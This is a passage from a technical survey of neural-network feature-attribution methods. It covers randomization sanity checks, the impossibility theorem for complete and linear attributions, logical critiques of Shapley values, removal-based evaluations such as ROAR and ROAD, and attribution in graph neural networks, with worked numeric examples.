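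A high similarity score, which looks like a failure, can come entirely from how a program prepares the image. Kernel SHAP's correlation of 0.87 on the edge measure is an example. The program first divides the photograph into regions along its visible edges and gives every pixel in a region the same score, so the borders are the same for any network. The scores themselves are computed only from the network's outputs, so they cannot be independent of the network. On the randomized ResNet-50, the output no longer depended on the regions at all, and Kernel SHAP correctly gave a constant map.

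The study also did not randomize the normalization layers or the weights that determine the transformer's attention, so some of the remaining similarity may reflect these trained parts of the network.

*Playing the Network Backward* also separates a map from the calculation behind it. It treats a backward pass as a set of weighted paths from the output to the pixels, and measures how much randomization changes those paths. For one version of LRP on the vision transformer, the paths changed about as much as they differ between two random networks. Yet the map kept a rank correlation of 0.45, the highest of any method. The calculation depended on the network's weights, but adding up the paths to each pixel removed much of that dependence. The paper accepts that such a map is still inadequate for debugging.

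Two other papers show how much the choice of measure matters. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three layers of VGG-16 and compared the maps from a variant of LRP before and after. The rank correlation was about 1.00 and the edge correlation about 0.99, but SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomized a vision transformer that produces its own explanations. The rank correlation between patches before and after was negative, and only 10.9% of the top tenth of patches were the same, when chance would give 10%. The cosine between the maps was 0.963, which on its own suggests a clear failure, but it was high because the maps were smooth and had no negative scores. Integrated gradients had a cosine of 0.628 on the same network.

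A map can also change by vanishing. In *GeoXplain* (2026), which explains the weather-forecasting model Aurora, every method's attributions shrank almost to zero once the whole network was randomized. An edge detector's output would have stayed the same, so the methods were not simply detecting edges. But this is little evidence about whether the trained model's map credits the right places.

### What failing and passing license

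Adebayo and colleagues describe the purpose of their tests more carefully than many later summaries do. They argue that every method ignores some changes to the network, and that a user should reject a method for a task if it ignores a change that matters to that task.

On this reading, the 2018 result still counts against guided backpropagation. If its map of a photograph is the same for a trained network and a completely random one, the map contains no evidence about what training has achieved, even if Yona and Greenfeld are right and the map is correct for both. A developer therefore can't use it to find out whether the trained network has learned the right thing, or whether its upper layers work.

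Guided maps do depend on the model in the images with two objects, so the result does not show that they are always independent of it. A map that changes little under partial randomization is also not necessarily unfaithful. Before calling it unfaithful, a tester should check how much the outputs changed, keep the signs when comparing maps, and estimate how similar the maps would be if they reflected only the image's structure.

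Passing a randomization test proves much less than failing one. A program that used the weights only to seed a random-number generator would pass, because it would give a completely different map for every network. The plain gradient also passes, yet it gives both inputs of the saturated network a score of zero. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that the maps of an interpretable transformer changed strongly under randomization, and wrongly took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model really uses. Sarpong and Commey treat the tests as necessary but not sufficient.

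## Do the scores predict how the model responds to changes?

In the sickness model used earlier to explain the Shapley value, a patient with both a fever and a cough gets an output of 2, and SHAP gives each symptom a score of 1. Curing either symptom alone would raise the output to 5, rather than lower it to 1 as a reader might expect from the scores. Curing both would lower the output to 0, and that fall of 2 matches the sum of the scores.

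The cough's score averages its effects with and without a fever, but this patient has a fever, so only the effect with a fever, −3, matters for what curing the cough would do. A randomization test would not detect this mistake, because the scores depend on the model.

A score of zero can mislead in the same way. If the model returned 0 for patients with both symptoms, each symptom would score 0, yet curing either one would still raise the output to 5. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials that concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on survival, but the values alone don't show this.

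### Same score, opposite behaviour

The problem can arise even without interacting features. With a single input and a reference of 0, completeness alone means the score at x must equal the output at x minus the output at 0. The table shows three functions that a small ReLU network can compute.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Score at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
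| g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.75) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| h(x) = x + 10·ReLU(0.5 − x) | 5 | 1 | 1.1 | −4 |

At x = 1, f is rising and g is falling, but they have the same score. The functions f and h are identical for every x above 0.5, but their scores have opposite signs. SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT all give these scores because they are complete.

The plain gradient is 1 for f, −2 for g and 1 for h, all of which are correct. Guided backpropagation is not complete, but it still gets g wrong. It blocks the negative signal from the second ReLU and gives 2, which wrongly implies that raising x would raise the output.

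### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen at any input and for any feature, under four conditions:

- The attribution method is complete.
- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.
- The class of models is rich enough. Whatever behaviour the user wants to detect near the input, the class contains models that behave that way there and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.
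- The reference reaches outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. A black image or the training data nearly always does.

SHAP and integrated gradients are complete and linear. DeepLIFT is complete, but its linearity depends on how a programmer writes the network, so the theorem only partly covers it.

If a model uses only one feature, linearity reduces that feature's score to the case of a single input. Completeness then makes the score equal to the output at x minus the average output over the references. Some of the references lie outside the neighbourhood of x, and changing the function there changes the average, and so the score, without changing the function near x. Any score is therefore compatible with any behaviour near x.

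Suppose a user has to decide from the score alone whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output. Sensitivity is the probability of a correct answer for the rising model on which the user does worst, and specificity is the same for falling models. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Flipping a coin is right half the time for both rising and falling models, and always answering "rising" is right for every rising model and wrong for every falling one. No rule based on the scores can do better than these guesses in the worst case, because a rising model and a falling model can have the same score.

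The theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores of SHAP and integrated gradients, which satisfy both axioms. Sarpong and Commey summarize it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is a different claim. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) does prove a result of that kind. It shows that no ranking of features from a single model can be faithful, stable and complete at once if the model's training features are collinear. It presents this as a limit on relying on one model, not as a criticism of SHAP.

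### From the worst case to trained networks

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the scores mislead in practice. All these methods correctly describe the behaviour of a linear model, and training may tend to produce networks that are closer to linear than g or h.

Bilodeau and colleagues derive how often the score at x = 1 has a different sign from the slope there for a simple family of functions, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a comes from a standard normal distribution. If n = 2 and the reference is −0.87 or 0.87 with equal probability, so its square averages 0.75, the score is a/4 − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31% of the time.

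Under the proposition, the rate is between 25% and 50% for any reference whose n-th power averages between ½ and 1. This claim is too general because the reference's own average also matters. If the reference is always 0.87, its square still averages 0.75, but the score becomes a/4 − 0.13 and the signs differ only about 1% of the time. This reference is close to the input, so the score describes nearly the same region as the slope.

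Their experiments are better evidence about real networks. They used five data sets of tables (wine origin, credit approval, chess endings, protein location and the age of abalone) and three of images (handwritten digits, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each data set they trained ten networks and explained 20 test examples. They then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction, using 20 values, and checked whether the scores could answer two questions:

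- Does raising the feature give a higher average output than lowering it? This matters for recourse, where someone wants to know how to get a different decision.
- Does the output vary more than it does for 80% of comparable changes? This matters for finding spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray that should not affect the diagnosis.

SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Three methods that use only the model's behavior near the input did much better on some of the tabular datasets: the gradient, the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input, and LIME. On the images, every method was close to random guessing.

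The tables are therefore good evidence that SHAP and integrated gradients can fail on ordinary trained networks, at least for changes of this size. The images are weaker evidence about SHAP in particular, because the researchers changed ten pixels per image, one at a time, but computed SHAP by blocking out groups of pixels. Its scores were therefore not designed to isolate a single pixel. Even the gradient failed on the images, which suggests that a 10% change was already too large for the slope at the original image to predict its effect.

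### Choosing the method for the question

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task first and then choosing a method that solves it. They prove that, for a small enough change, the gradient reliably detects whether the output is sensitive to a feature, which complete and linear methods cannot guarantee. For a larger change, the user can run the model on the changed inputs.

Running the model can also take less computation than calculating the scores. In the experiments, 20 runs of the network were enough to establish the correct answer for one feature. The SHAP scores for the tabular data were averaged over 100 references and 500 coalitions, but still often led to the wrong answer.

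The number of model runs needed rises quickly when several features change together, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example with ten pixels and a model whose output never changes faster than its input. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with a probability above 90% and no false alarms, whether a 5% change in the pixels can move the output by more than 1%. That many runs is feasible for an audit, but not for every prediction of a large model.

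SHAP scores can still predict the effect of changes that match their definition, such as moving a feature to its average in the linear loan model. In a nonlinear model, a feature's score averages the effects of such changes over many coalitions, most of which differ from the applicant's actual situation.

### Features that cannot change the prediction

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, base a separate criticism on logic. They consider sets of features that guarantee a prediction, meaning that the prediction stays the same as long as those features keep their current values, whatever values the others take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set from which no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee, and irrelevant otherwise.

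Their example is a decision tree with four features, each 0 or 1. It returns 1 if x1 is 0 and exactly one of x2, x3 and x4 is 1, and otherwise returns 0. For the input (0, 0, 0, 0), the output is 0. x1 is irrelevant because the output stays 0 whatever x1 is, as long as x2, x3 and x4 stay at 0. The other three are relevant because changing any one of them changes the output to 1.

If all 16 inputs are equally common, the Shapley values are 0.172 for x1 and −0.120 for each of the others. The irrelevant feature, x1, has the largest score, but changing it would not change the output.

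The positive score for x1 does reflect its effect on the average output. Only three of the 16 inputs give an output of 1, and all three have x1 = 0, so learning that x1 is 0 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. If x1 were 1, changing one of the other features would no longer affect the output. So x1 contributes to the output in the averaged sense that the Shapley value defines, even though it is logically irrelevant to this prediction.

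The main reply to the critique is that relevance and contribution are different notions, so a method that measures one need not agree with the other. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, anticipate a similar reply, that some methods aim to rank features rather than select a sufficient set. They still call the scores misleading, because people will use the ranking to decide which features to examine. The critique is convincing against that use, but it doesn't show that the scores are wrong as averages.

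Marques-Silva and Huang also checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features, using all 16 inputs for each function. They report how many functions have each problem for at least one input. Dividing their counts of individual cases by the roughly one million predictions gives a different impression.

| Problem | Functions affected | Predictions affected |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.67% | 74.6% |
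| An irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one, ignoring signs | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score, ignoring signs | 1.90% | 0.16% |

Cases like the decision tree example are therefore rare, but it is not unusual for the scores to rank some features in the wrong order. Both columns count every possible function equally, so the rates may differ for trained models, which are not a random sample of functions. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that functions with misleading Shapley values exist for any number of features above two or three. The problem is therefore not confined to tiny models, but the proof does not show how common it is in larger ones.

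### A value function based on guarantees

The same researchers later changed their diagnosis. In 2023 they called the use of Shapley values in explanations fundamentally flawed, but *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problems solely to the value function and keeps the Shapley formula. The replacement value function is

v(S) = 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction, and 0 otherwise.

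*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) shows the effect with a small model. The model returns 1 whenever x1 is 1. When x1 is 0, it returns −0.5 if x2 is 0 and 1.5 if x2 is 1. The prediction to explain is the output of 1 at (1, 1), and all four combinations of x1 and x2 are equally common.

| Value function | Neither | Only x1 | Only x2 | Both | Scores |
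|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | (0, 0.25) |
| Guarantee | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |

At (1, 1), changing x2 doesn't change the output, while changing x1 raises it to 1.5. Yet the ordinary scores give all the credit to x2. Knowing x1 raises the average output by 0.25 when x2 is unknown and lowers it by 0.25 when x2 is known, so the two effects cancel and x1 scores 0. The new value function gives all the credit to x1. For the decision tree, it gives 0 to x1 and ⅓ to each of the other features.

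A score based on guarantees loses information too. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) shows that such a score is never negative, so it cannot distinguish a feature that raises the output from one that lowers it. It also ignores how much the output changes. Fever and cough would get ½ each, because neither symptom alone guarantees an output of 2, and they would still get ½ each if the output for a single symptom were 500 instead of 5. For a model with a continuous output, the user has to choose how large a difference in output counts as a change. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the critique of SHAP scores to such models, including ones whose output never changes abruptly.

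Checking a guarantee is hard for a large network, because it must hold for every possible value of the other features. Létoffé and colleagues describe a program, nuSHAP, that checks only a sample of inputs. It treats a set of features as a guarantee if no example in the sample contradicts it, which is weaker than a real guarantee.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the five most important features according to nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 data sets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to higher-ranked features. The average was 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises, about 0.7 for another decision tree, and 0 for a network that reads handwritten digits. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the two programs' results, which is too strong for the decision trees. For the digits, the disagreement confirms that the two programs measure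 different things. It would count as an error in SHAP only if SHAP were supposed to measure relevance, which Létoffé and colleagues assume in their definition of "misleading".

### Removal tests step by step

Most researchers check scores against changes in a simpler way, with a removal test:

1. Compute the scores for one prediction and rank the features.
2. Replace the highest-ranked feature, or a small group of them, with a stand-in value such as black, a blur or the average.
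3. Run the network again and record the output for the original class.
4. Continue down the ranking, then average the resulting curves over many inputs.
5. Compare the curve with those of other methods and of a random ranking.

A faster fall counts as a better result. A common variant starts from an empty input and adds the highest-ranked features first, so a faster rise is better.

For the maximum of 5, 4 and 0, with a stand-in of 0, removing the 5 lowers the output to 4, and then removing the 4 lowers it to 0. The SHAP scores (3, 2, 0) rank the inputs in this order. The scores (5, 0, 0) also put the 5 first but tie the other two, so the test may remove the 0 next, which leaves the output at 4 for another step. The test can therefore reveal that (5, 0, 0) missed the second input, but it can't distinguish (3, 2, 0) from (4.9, 0.1, 0) because it uses only the order of the scores.

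Removing either fever or cough first moves the output from 2 to 5, and removing the other then moves it to 0. Every possible pair of scores therefore gets the same curve, so the test can't distinguish between them. A test that removes features cumulatively also provides little information about what happens when each one changes alone.

Results depend on what replaces the altered inputs and which output the tester measures. This helps explain why guided backpropagation did poorly in the digit-erasing test, which compared two classes, but well when Binder and colleagues blurred patches of photographs. DeepLIFT with RevealCancel did best on the digits, but DeepLIFT did badly in the removal test on the genomic model.

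### Holes in the input

A photograph with a grey patch is unlike the images the network was trained on. If the output falls, the cause may be the loss of the information under the patch or the patch itself.

The model 101·x1 − 100·x2 from the discussion of absent features, where x2 always copies x1 in real data, illustrates this. At (1, 1) its output is 1. Setting x1 to 0 lowers the output to −100, and setting x2 to 0 raises it to 101. These large changes correctly describe how the model responds to inputs where x1 and x2 differ, but they don't measure how much information was lost, since each feature contains all the information in the other.

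Retraining avoids the problem. In ROAR (remove and retrain), the tester removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with these gaps, they are no longer unfamiliar inputs. If its accuracy falls further than it does after removing random pixels, the highest-ranked pixels must contain information about the class.

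Hooker, Erhan and colleagues introduced this test in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). On large photo datasets, the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking. Averaging the squared gradients of many noisy copies of the image did clearly better, as did taking the variance of the gradients. The study did not test DeepLIFT or SHAP.

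The ROAR results are weaker evidence against the three methods than they seem, because ROAR tests a retrained model instead of the one the scores explain. In the example with the copied feature, the model f = x1 uses only x1, and a faithful attribution can give x1 all the credit. But if the tester removes x1 from all the data, a new model can use x2 and lose no accuracy, so the correct attribution looks worthless. ROAR measures how much information the chosen features hold that the remaining ones do not. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are so similar that a retrained network can often recover the class from the pixels that are left. The difference between what a model uses and what information its inputs hold resembles the difference between interventional and conditional SHAP scores.

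The position of the removed pixels can also reveal the class. Suppose an attribution always selects pixels on the left for one class and on the right for another. The new network can then reach perfect accuracy using only the position of the gap, so the test would fail the attribution for selecting pixels consistently.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem with a test called ROAD. ROAD fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and a little noise, which makes the gap harder to see. It then uses the original network without retraining, so it takes much less computation and tests the model that the user wants to explain. But ROAD cannot make every filled image realistic, and the result still depends on how it fills the gaps.

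### Changing features inside a language model

Some recent work avoids damaged inputs by changing a network's internal activity. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a language model's activity into components, each ideally with one recognisable meaning. They took 32,768 components from the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, as it processed sentences from film reviews.

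They then trained two small classifiers, or probes, to tell positive from negative reviews using these components. One was linear and the other had a hidden layer of 32 ReLUs. They computed SHAP values for the probes' outputs, exactly for the linear probe and with Deep SHAP for the other. To measure causal effects, they increased one component at a time at the end of the sentence and recorded how much GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

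The main comparison covers 116 components that the linear probe used and that were active in at least 5% of sentences. It correlates each component's average score with its measured effect, once ignoring signs to test importance and once including them to test direction.

| Scores | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410 |
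| Deep SHAP, probe with a hidden layer | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Integrated gradients, probe with a hidden layer | 0.278 | −0.046 |

The agreement on importance is modest but statistically significant. Neither version of SHAP shows significant agreement on direction, while the linear probe's weights agree fairly well.

The scores probably fail to predict direction because they are averaged. For a linear probe, a component's SHAP score in one sentence is its weight multiplied by the difference between its activity and the average activity in the reference sentences. Averaged over many sentences of the same kind, that difference is close to zero, and its sign is a matter of chance. Suppose a component has a weight of 2 and an average activity of 0.30 in the explained sentences and 0.35 in the references. Its average score is −0.1, even though increasing the component raises the probe's output. Deep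 SHAP has the same problem, because swapping the input with the reference reverses the sign of every score.

Scores for single sentences do not have this flaw. Xie and Al-Moubayed set one component at a time to zero in each of 100 sentences and found a weak positive correlation between signed scores and signed effects, averaging 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.10 for the other. These correlations are better evidence of how well SHAP explains individual predictions than the near-zero averages are.

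These results are still not a clean test of SHAP, because SHAP explained the probe while the experiment measured GPT-2's output. A component can help a probe recognise a positive review even if GPT-2 doesn't use it to choose the next word. SHAP's scores could therefore be faithful to the probe and still fail to predict how GPT-2's output changes. GPT-2's choice between two words is also a rough measure of sentiment. It moved in the expected direction in only 70% of cases when the researchers added an emotional phrase or word, and 77% when they deleted one.

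The experiment does show that agreement between methods is poor evidence of faithfulness. For the probe with a hidden layer, scores from SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but much more weakly with the measured effects. Agreement is lower in other comparisons. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

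Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited 100 sentences and tested whether the scores identified the components whose activity had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP reached 0.79 when the edit added a positive or negative clause but only 0.52 when it deleted an emotional word. They suggest the result for deletions is low because deleting a word changes many components slightly. The reference may also contribute. About 87% of the components' values are zero, so a component that becomes inactive after a deletion ends up close to its reference value, and SHAP gives it almost no score.

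## Attributing a graph network's output to node features

An image classifier receives a fixed grid of pixels, but the layout of a graph can vary. A molecule, for example, is a graph whose nodes are atoms and whose edges are bonds. Each node has features, such as the atom's element and the number of hydrogens attached to it. A graph neural network takes both the features and the edges as input. The simplest way to explain its output is to hold the edges fixed and score only the features, because the methods for images then need few changes.

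### Message passing

In each layer, a node receives its neighbours' current values, combines them, and applies weights and a ReLU:

h′ᵥ = ReLU(W · combine{hᵤ : u is a neighbour of v} + b).

Here hᵤ is the list of values at node u, which in the first layer are its features. All nodes share the weights W and bias b, and many networks also include the node's own values. After one layer, a node's values depend on its immediate neighbours, and after two layers they also depend on the neighbours' neighbours. To make one prediction for the whole graph, the network combines the values of all the nodes in a last step called the readout.

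*Explaining GNN over Evolving Graphs using Information Flow* (Liu, Zhang and Xie, 2021) lists the sum, the mean and the maximum as ways of combining neighbours. With the edges fixed, the sum and the mean are weighted sums. *Layerwise Relevance Visualization in Convolutional Text Graph Classifiers* (Schwarzenberg, Hübner and colleagues, 2019) uses this property to run layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) through a graph network, treating each graph layer as two ordinary layers. One applies the weight matrix W to each node separately, and the other adds up the neighbours, weighted by the graph's connections. Gradients, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT can pass through both layers under their usual rules.

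Suppose a node has three neighbours with one feature each, 5, 4 and 0, and outputs their combined value.

| Combined by | Output | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 9 | (1, 1, 1) | (5, 4, 0) |
| Mean | 3 | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | (1.67, 1.33, 0) |
| Maximum | 5 | (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 0) |

For the sum and the mean, DeepLIFT with a zero reference gives the same scores as gradient times input. Guided backpropagation gives the same map as the gradient in all three rows, because there is no ReLU. For the maximum, backpropagation sends the whole signal to a single neighbour, whereas Deep SHAP's rule gives (3, 2, 0).

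The methods differ more when the network contains a ReLU. Suppose a node should output 1 if at least one neighbour is sick, with sick coded as 1 and healthy as 0. A layer that sums its neighbours' values can compute this as 1 − ReLU(1 − Σxᵤ). With two sick neighbours, it saturates like the earlier network, so the gradient and guided backpropagation give both neighbours 0, while DeepLIFT gives each ½. A layer that takes the maximum returns the same output, but its gradient typically gives one sick neighbour 1 and the other 0, even though the two are identical.

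### One infected node, three explanations

Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019) tested attribution methods on a task much like this in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*. Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, call it the first work to focus on explanation techniques for graph networks. However, *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018) had already applied integrated gradients to molecules.

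In the infection task, each node is a person who is sick or healthy, and immune or not. Each edge is a relationship that is virtual or not. A sick person infects everyone they have a non-virtual edge to, except people who are immune. Baldassarre and Azizpour trained a network with one message-passing layer on 100,000 random graphs to predict each person's state after one step. They then compared three explanations of why a healthy person, node 2, becomes infected:

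- The squared gradient gave a high score to node 2 itself, because the output would be higher if node 2 had been sicker at the start.
- Guided backpropagation identified node 1, the sick neighbour, but gave very little to the edge between them.
- LRP gave positive scores to node 1's sickness and to the fact that the edge was not virtual. It gave a negative score to node 2 for being healthy at the start.

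Baldassarre and Azizpour found LRP's explanation the most natural because it is closest to how a person would describe cause and effect. This is evidence that the explanation is plausible. The gradient's explanation is also correct, but it measures how the output responds to small changes in the input.

LRP's negative score for node 2 depends on how the researchers coded the features. They used −1 for healthy and +1 for sick because this coding helps relevance reach the inputs. If healthy had been coded as 0, that feature would have added nothing to any weighted sum and scored 0, so the choice of coding acts as a choice of reference.

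Guided backpropagation did worse on people who were immune. Immunity lowers the output, so its gradient is negative and the method discards it. For one immune person who stayed healthy, the guided map highlighted a sick neighbour, which is a reason to expect that person to get sick. The gradient and LRP both identified the immunity.

Baldassarre and Azizpour also compared networks that used the maximum with networks that used the sum. When a person had two sick neighbours, all three methods identified only one of them in the network with the maximum, but both in the network with the sum. With the sum, however, many small contributions can add up to a wrong prediction. In one example, the network with the sum wrongly predicted the state of an immune person surrounded by sick neighbours. For networks that use the maximum, they suggest searching for every input that would have led to a similar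 prediction if it had been the largest.

### Solubility

The other task was to predict how well organic molecules dissolve in water, using measurements of about 1,000 molecules. Predictions were much worse with the maximum than with the sum or the mean, probably because solubility depends on the whole molecule.

Baldassarre and Azizpour used only LRP to explain these predictions. It gave positive scores to groups of oxygen and hydrogen on the outside of a molecule, and negative scores to long hydrocarbon chains and repeated aromatic rings. These scores agree with textbook chemistry, but that is weak evidence of faithfulness.

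The researchers also ran a more direct check on one molecule. They altered or removed its high-scoring atoms and bonds step by step, keeping the molecule valid, and the predicted solubility fell. They did not report what happened when they altered low-scoring atoms instead.

### Networks with known rules

In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of 14 graph networks by hand to avoid uncertainty about what each network has learned. Each network detects one pattern of atoms, and they check whether attribution methods find that pattern in real molecules. Each network has two versions. One uses the maximum over all atoms as its readout, and the other has a readout that cannot exceed 1, however many copies of the pattern there are.

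The table shows the average chance that an atom in the pattern scores higher than one outside it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Maximum | Capped readout |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.987 | 0.989 |

These results match the small examples. With the maximum, the three gradient methods credit only one copy of a repeated pattern. With the capped readout, the output is saturated, so the gradient and gradient times input fail, but integrated gradients still works.

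The Shapley values do well with both readouts, but they often rank a few atoms wrongly when the pattern is large. Taking more samples reduced this error, so at least part of it comes from estimating the values from samples. Matuszek and colleagues did not test DeepLIFT or guided backpropagation, and they warn that their results don't show how often such failures occur in trained networks.

### There is no neutral atom

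An atom's features have no natural zero to use as a reference, unlike an image's pixels, which can all be set to black and still form an image. Networks usually code an atom's element as a list of numbers, one for each possible element. If the only options are carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, carbon is (1, 0, 0) and oxygen is (0, 0, 1). Neither (0, 0, 0) nor an average such as (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) represents an atom. Carbon would be a realistic reference, but every carbon atom would then score zero for its element, as black pixels do when the reference is a black image.

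Most researchers still use an all-zero reference. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference for which the network's score is near zero, but a trained network may give any output for an all-zero molecule. The 2018 chemistry paper solved this by training the network on the reference. Two-thirds of the examples in each training batch were copies of the all-zero molecule, half labeled 1 and half labeled 0, so the network learned to give it a probability of 0.5. This makes the reference neutral, but it changes the model, so it doesn't help explain a model that is already trained.

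In the main networks built by Matuszek and colleagues, setting an atom's features to zero amounts to removing it. Each message is a product of terms for the sender, the receiver and the bond, so an atom with all-zero features neither sends nor receives anything. Integrated gradients can still go wrong between the reference and the molecule, where it runs the network on atoms whose features are scaled to fractions of their real values.

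One of their networks looks for a pattern around a nitrogen atom and has a separate unit for nitrogens with four carbon neighbours. When every input is scaled by α, each carbon's message is α³, and this unit computes

ReLU(4α³ − 3).

The unit turns on when α reaches about 0.91. Above that value, integrated gradients can credit all four carbons, including one outside the pattern, although the network detects the pattern with or without that carbon because it handles nitrogens with three carbon neighbours separately. In about 15% of the molecules with this pattern, integrated gradients failed to rank all the pattern's atoms above the rest. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule would not run the network on fractions of atoms, but it could still make other errors.

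A more conventional network from the same study detects molecules that contain both fluorine and a carbon–oxygen double bond. It represents oxygen internally by five zeros, the same as the reference. Replacing the oxygen with the reference therefore changes nothing, so integrated gradients and Shapley values gave it no credit. They also did not properly credit the atom attached to the fluorine. Its representation is not zero, but the network's output depends only on the atom's presence, not its features.

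How much the reference matters also depends on the test. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, conclude that zero is not a reasonable reference for graphs, but the large differences they found were for edges. For node features, they measured how well explanations predicted the effect of random changes of up to 20% of the features' range. On Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, the error was 0.03 with either a zero or a random reference, and 0.02 with the plain gradient. This comparison leaves out part of the reference's effect, because Wang and colleagues used the average gradient along the line from the reference to the input without multiplying it by the difference between the two.

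### When every feature is the same

Suppose a node's output is the sum of its neighbours' features, and every feature in the data equals 1. With three neighbours, the output is 3. A zero reference gives each neighbour a score of 1, and deleting a neighbour lowers the output by the same amount.

The mean of the data is another common reference. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025), for example, uses it with DeepLIFT to approximate Shapley values. Here the mean is 1, so no feature differs from its reference and every score is 0, even though deleting a neighbour lowers the output by 1.

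The zeros are consistent with completeness, because the output at the reference is also 3. Shapley values computed by drawing absent features from the data are also 0, since every value that could be drawn is 1. The scores correctly show that no feature has an unusual value. The output depends on the number of neighbours, which is encoded in the edges.

A zero reference is not always the better choice, as the other ways of combining neighbours show.

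| Combined by | Output | Scores, reference 0 | Scores, reference 1 | Effect of deleting one neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3 | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | −1 |
| Mean | 1 | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Maximum | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

If a graph network averages the features of three neighbours, each equal to 1, setting one feature to 0 lowers the output by ⅓. Deleting that neighbour changes nothing, because the other two still average 1. If the network sums the features instead, either change lowers the output by 1. A zero reference therefore matches deletion for the sum but not for the mean.

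Constant features are common. Li and colleagues note that BA-Shapes, a synthetic graph used in many tests, has no node features. Categorical features also contain a hidden constant, because the numbers that code an atom's element always add up to 1. Suppose a node adds 5 for each carbon neighbour and 7 for each oxygen neighbour. With one of each, its output is 12. If the two elements are equally common, the mean reference is half carbon and half oxygen, which adds 6 per neighbour. Carbon then scores −1 and oxygen +1, although deleting the carbon would lower the output by 5.

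To explain why a prediction changes when a graph gains an edge, Liu and colleagues run DeepLIFT with a different reference, the graph before the change. They set the reference value to zero for any message that travels along the new edge, because that message could not have arrived before. If the node above had two neighbours and gains a third, its output rises from 2 to 3, and DeepLIFT credits the full increase of 1 to the new neighbour. This works because the reference differs from the current graph in its edges as well as its features.

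### From feature scores to node scores

An atom can have dozens of features, but people usually want one score per atom. *Fragment-Level Graph Encoding for Interpretable Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) adds up the scores of a node's features, while Matuszek and colleagues add up their absolute values. The two methods can rank the same two nodes in opposite orders.

| | Element | Charge | Sum | Sum of absolute values |
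|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atom A | 3 | −3 | 0 | 6 |
| Atom B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The plain sum preserves completeness, but atom A looks irrelevant because its two effects cancel. The absolute values show that atom A matters, but not whether it raises or lowers the output. Schwarzenberg and colleagues avoid cancellation by using LRP's z⁺-rule, which also removes any evidence against the prediction.

The scores for the numbers that encode a single category should be summed with their signs, because those numbers describe one fact. In the example with carbon and oxygen, the carbon atom's score of −1 is the sum of 2.5 for being carbon and −3.5 for not being oxygen. Adding the absolute values would give both atoms a score of 6. For features with separate meanings, such as element and charge, Baldassarre and Azizpour prefer to show each score separately.

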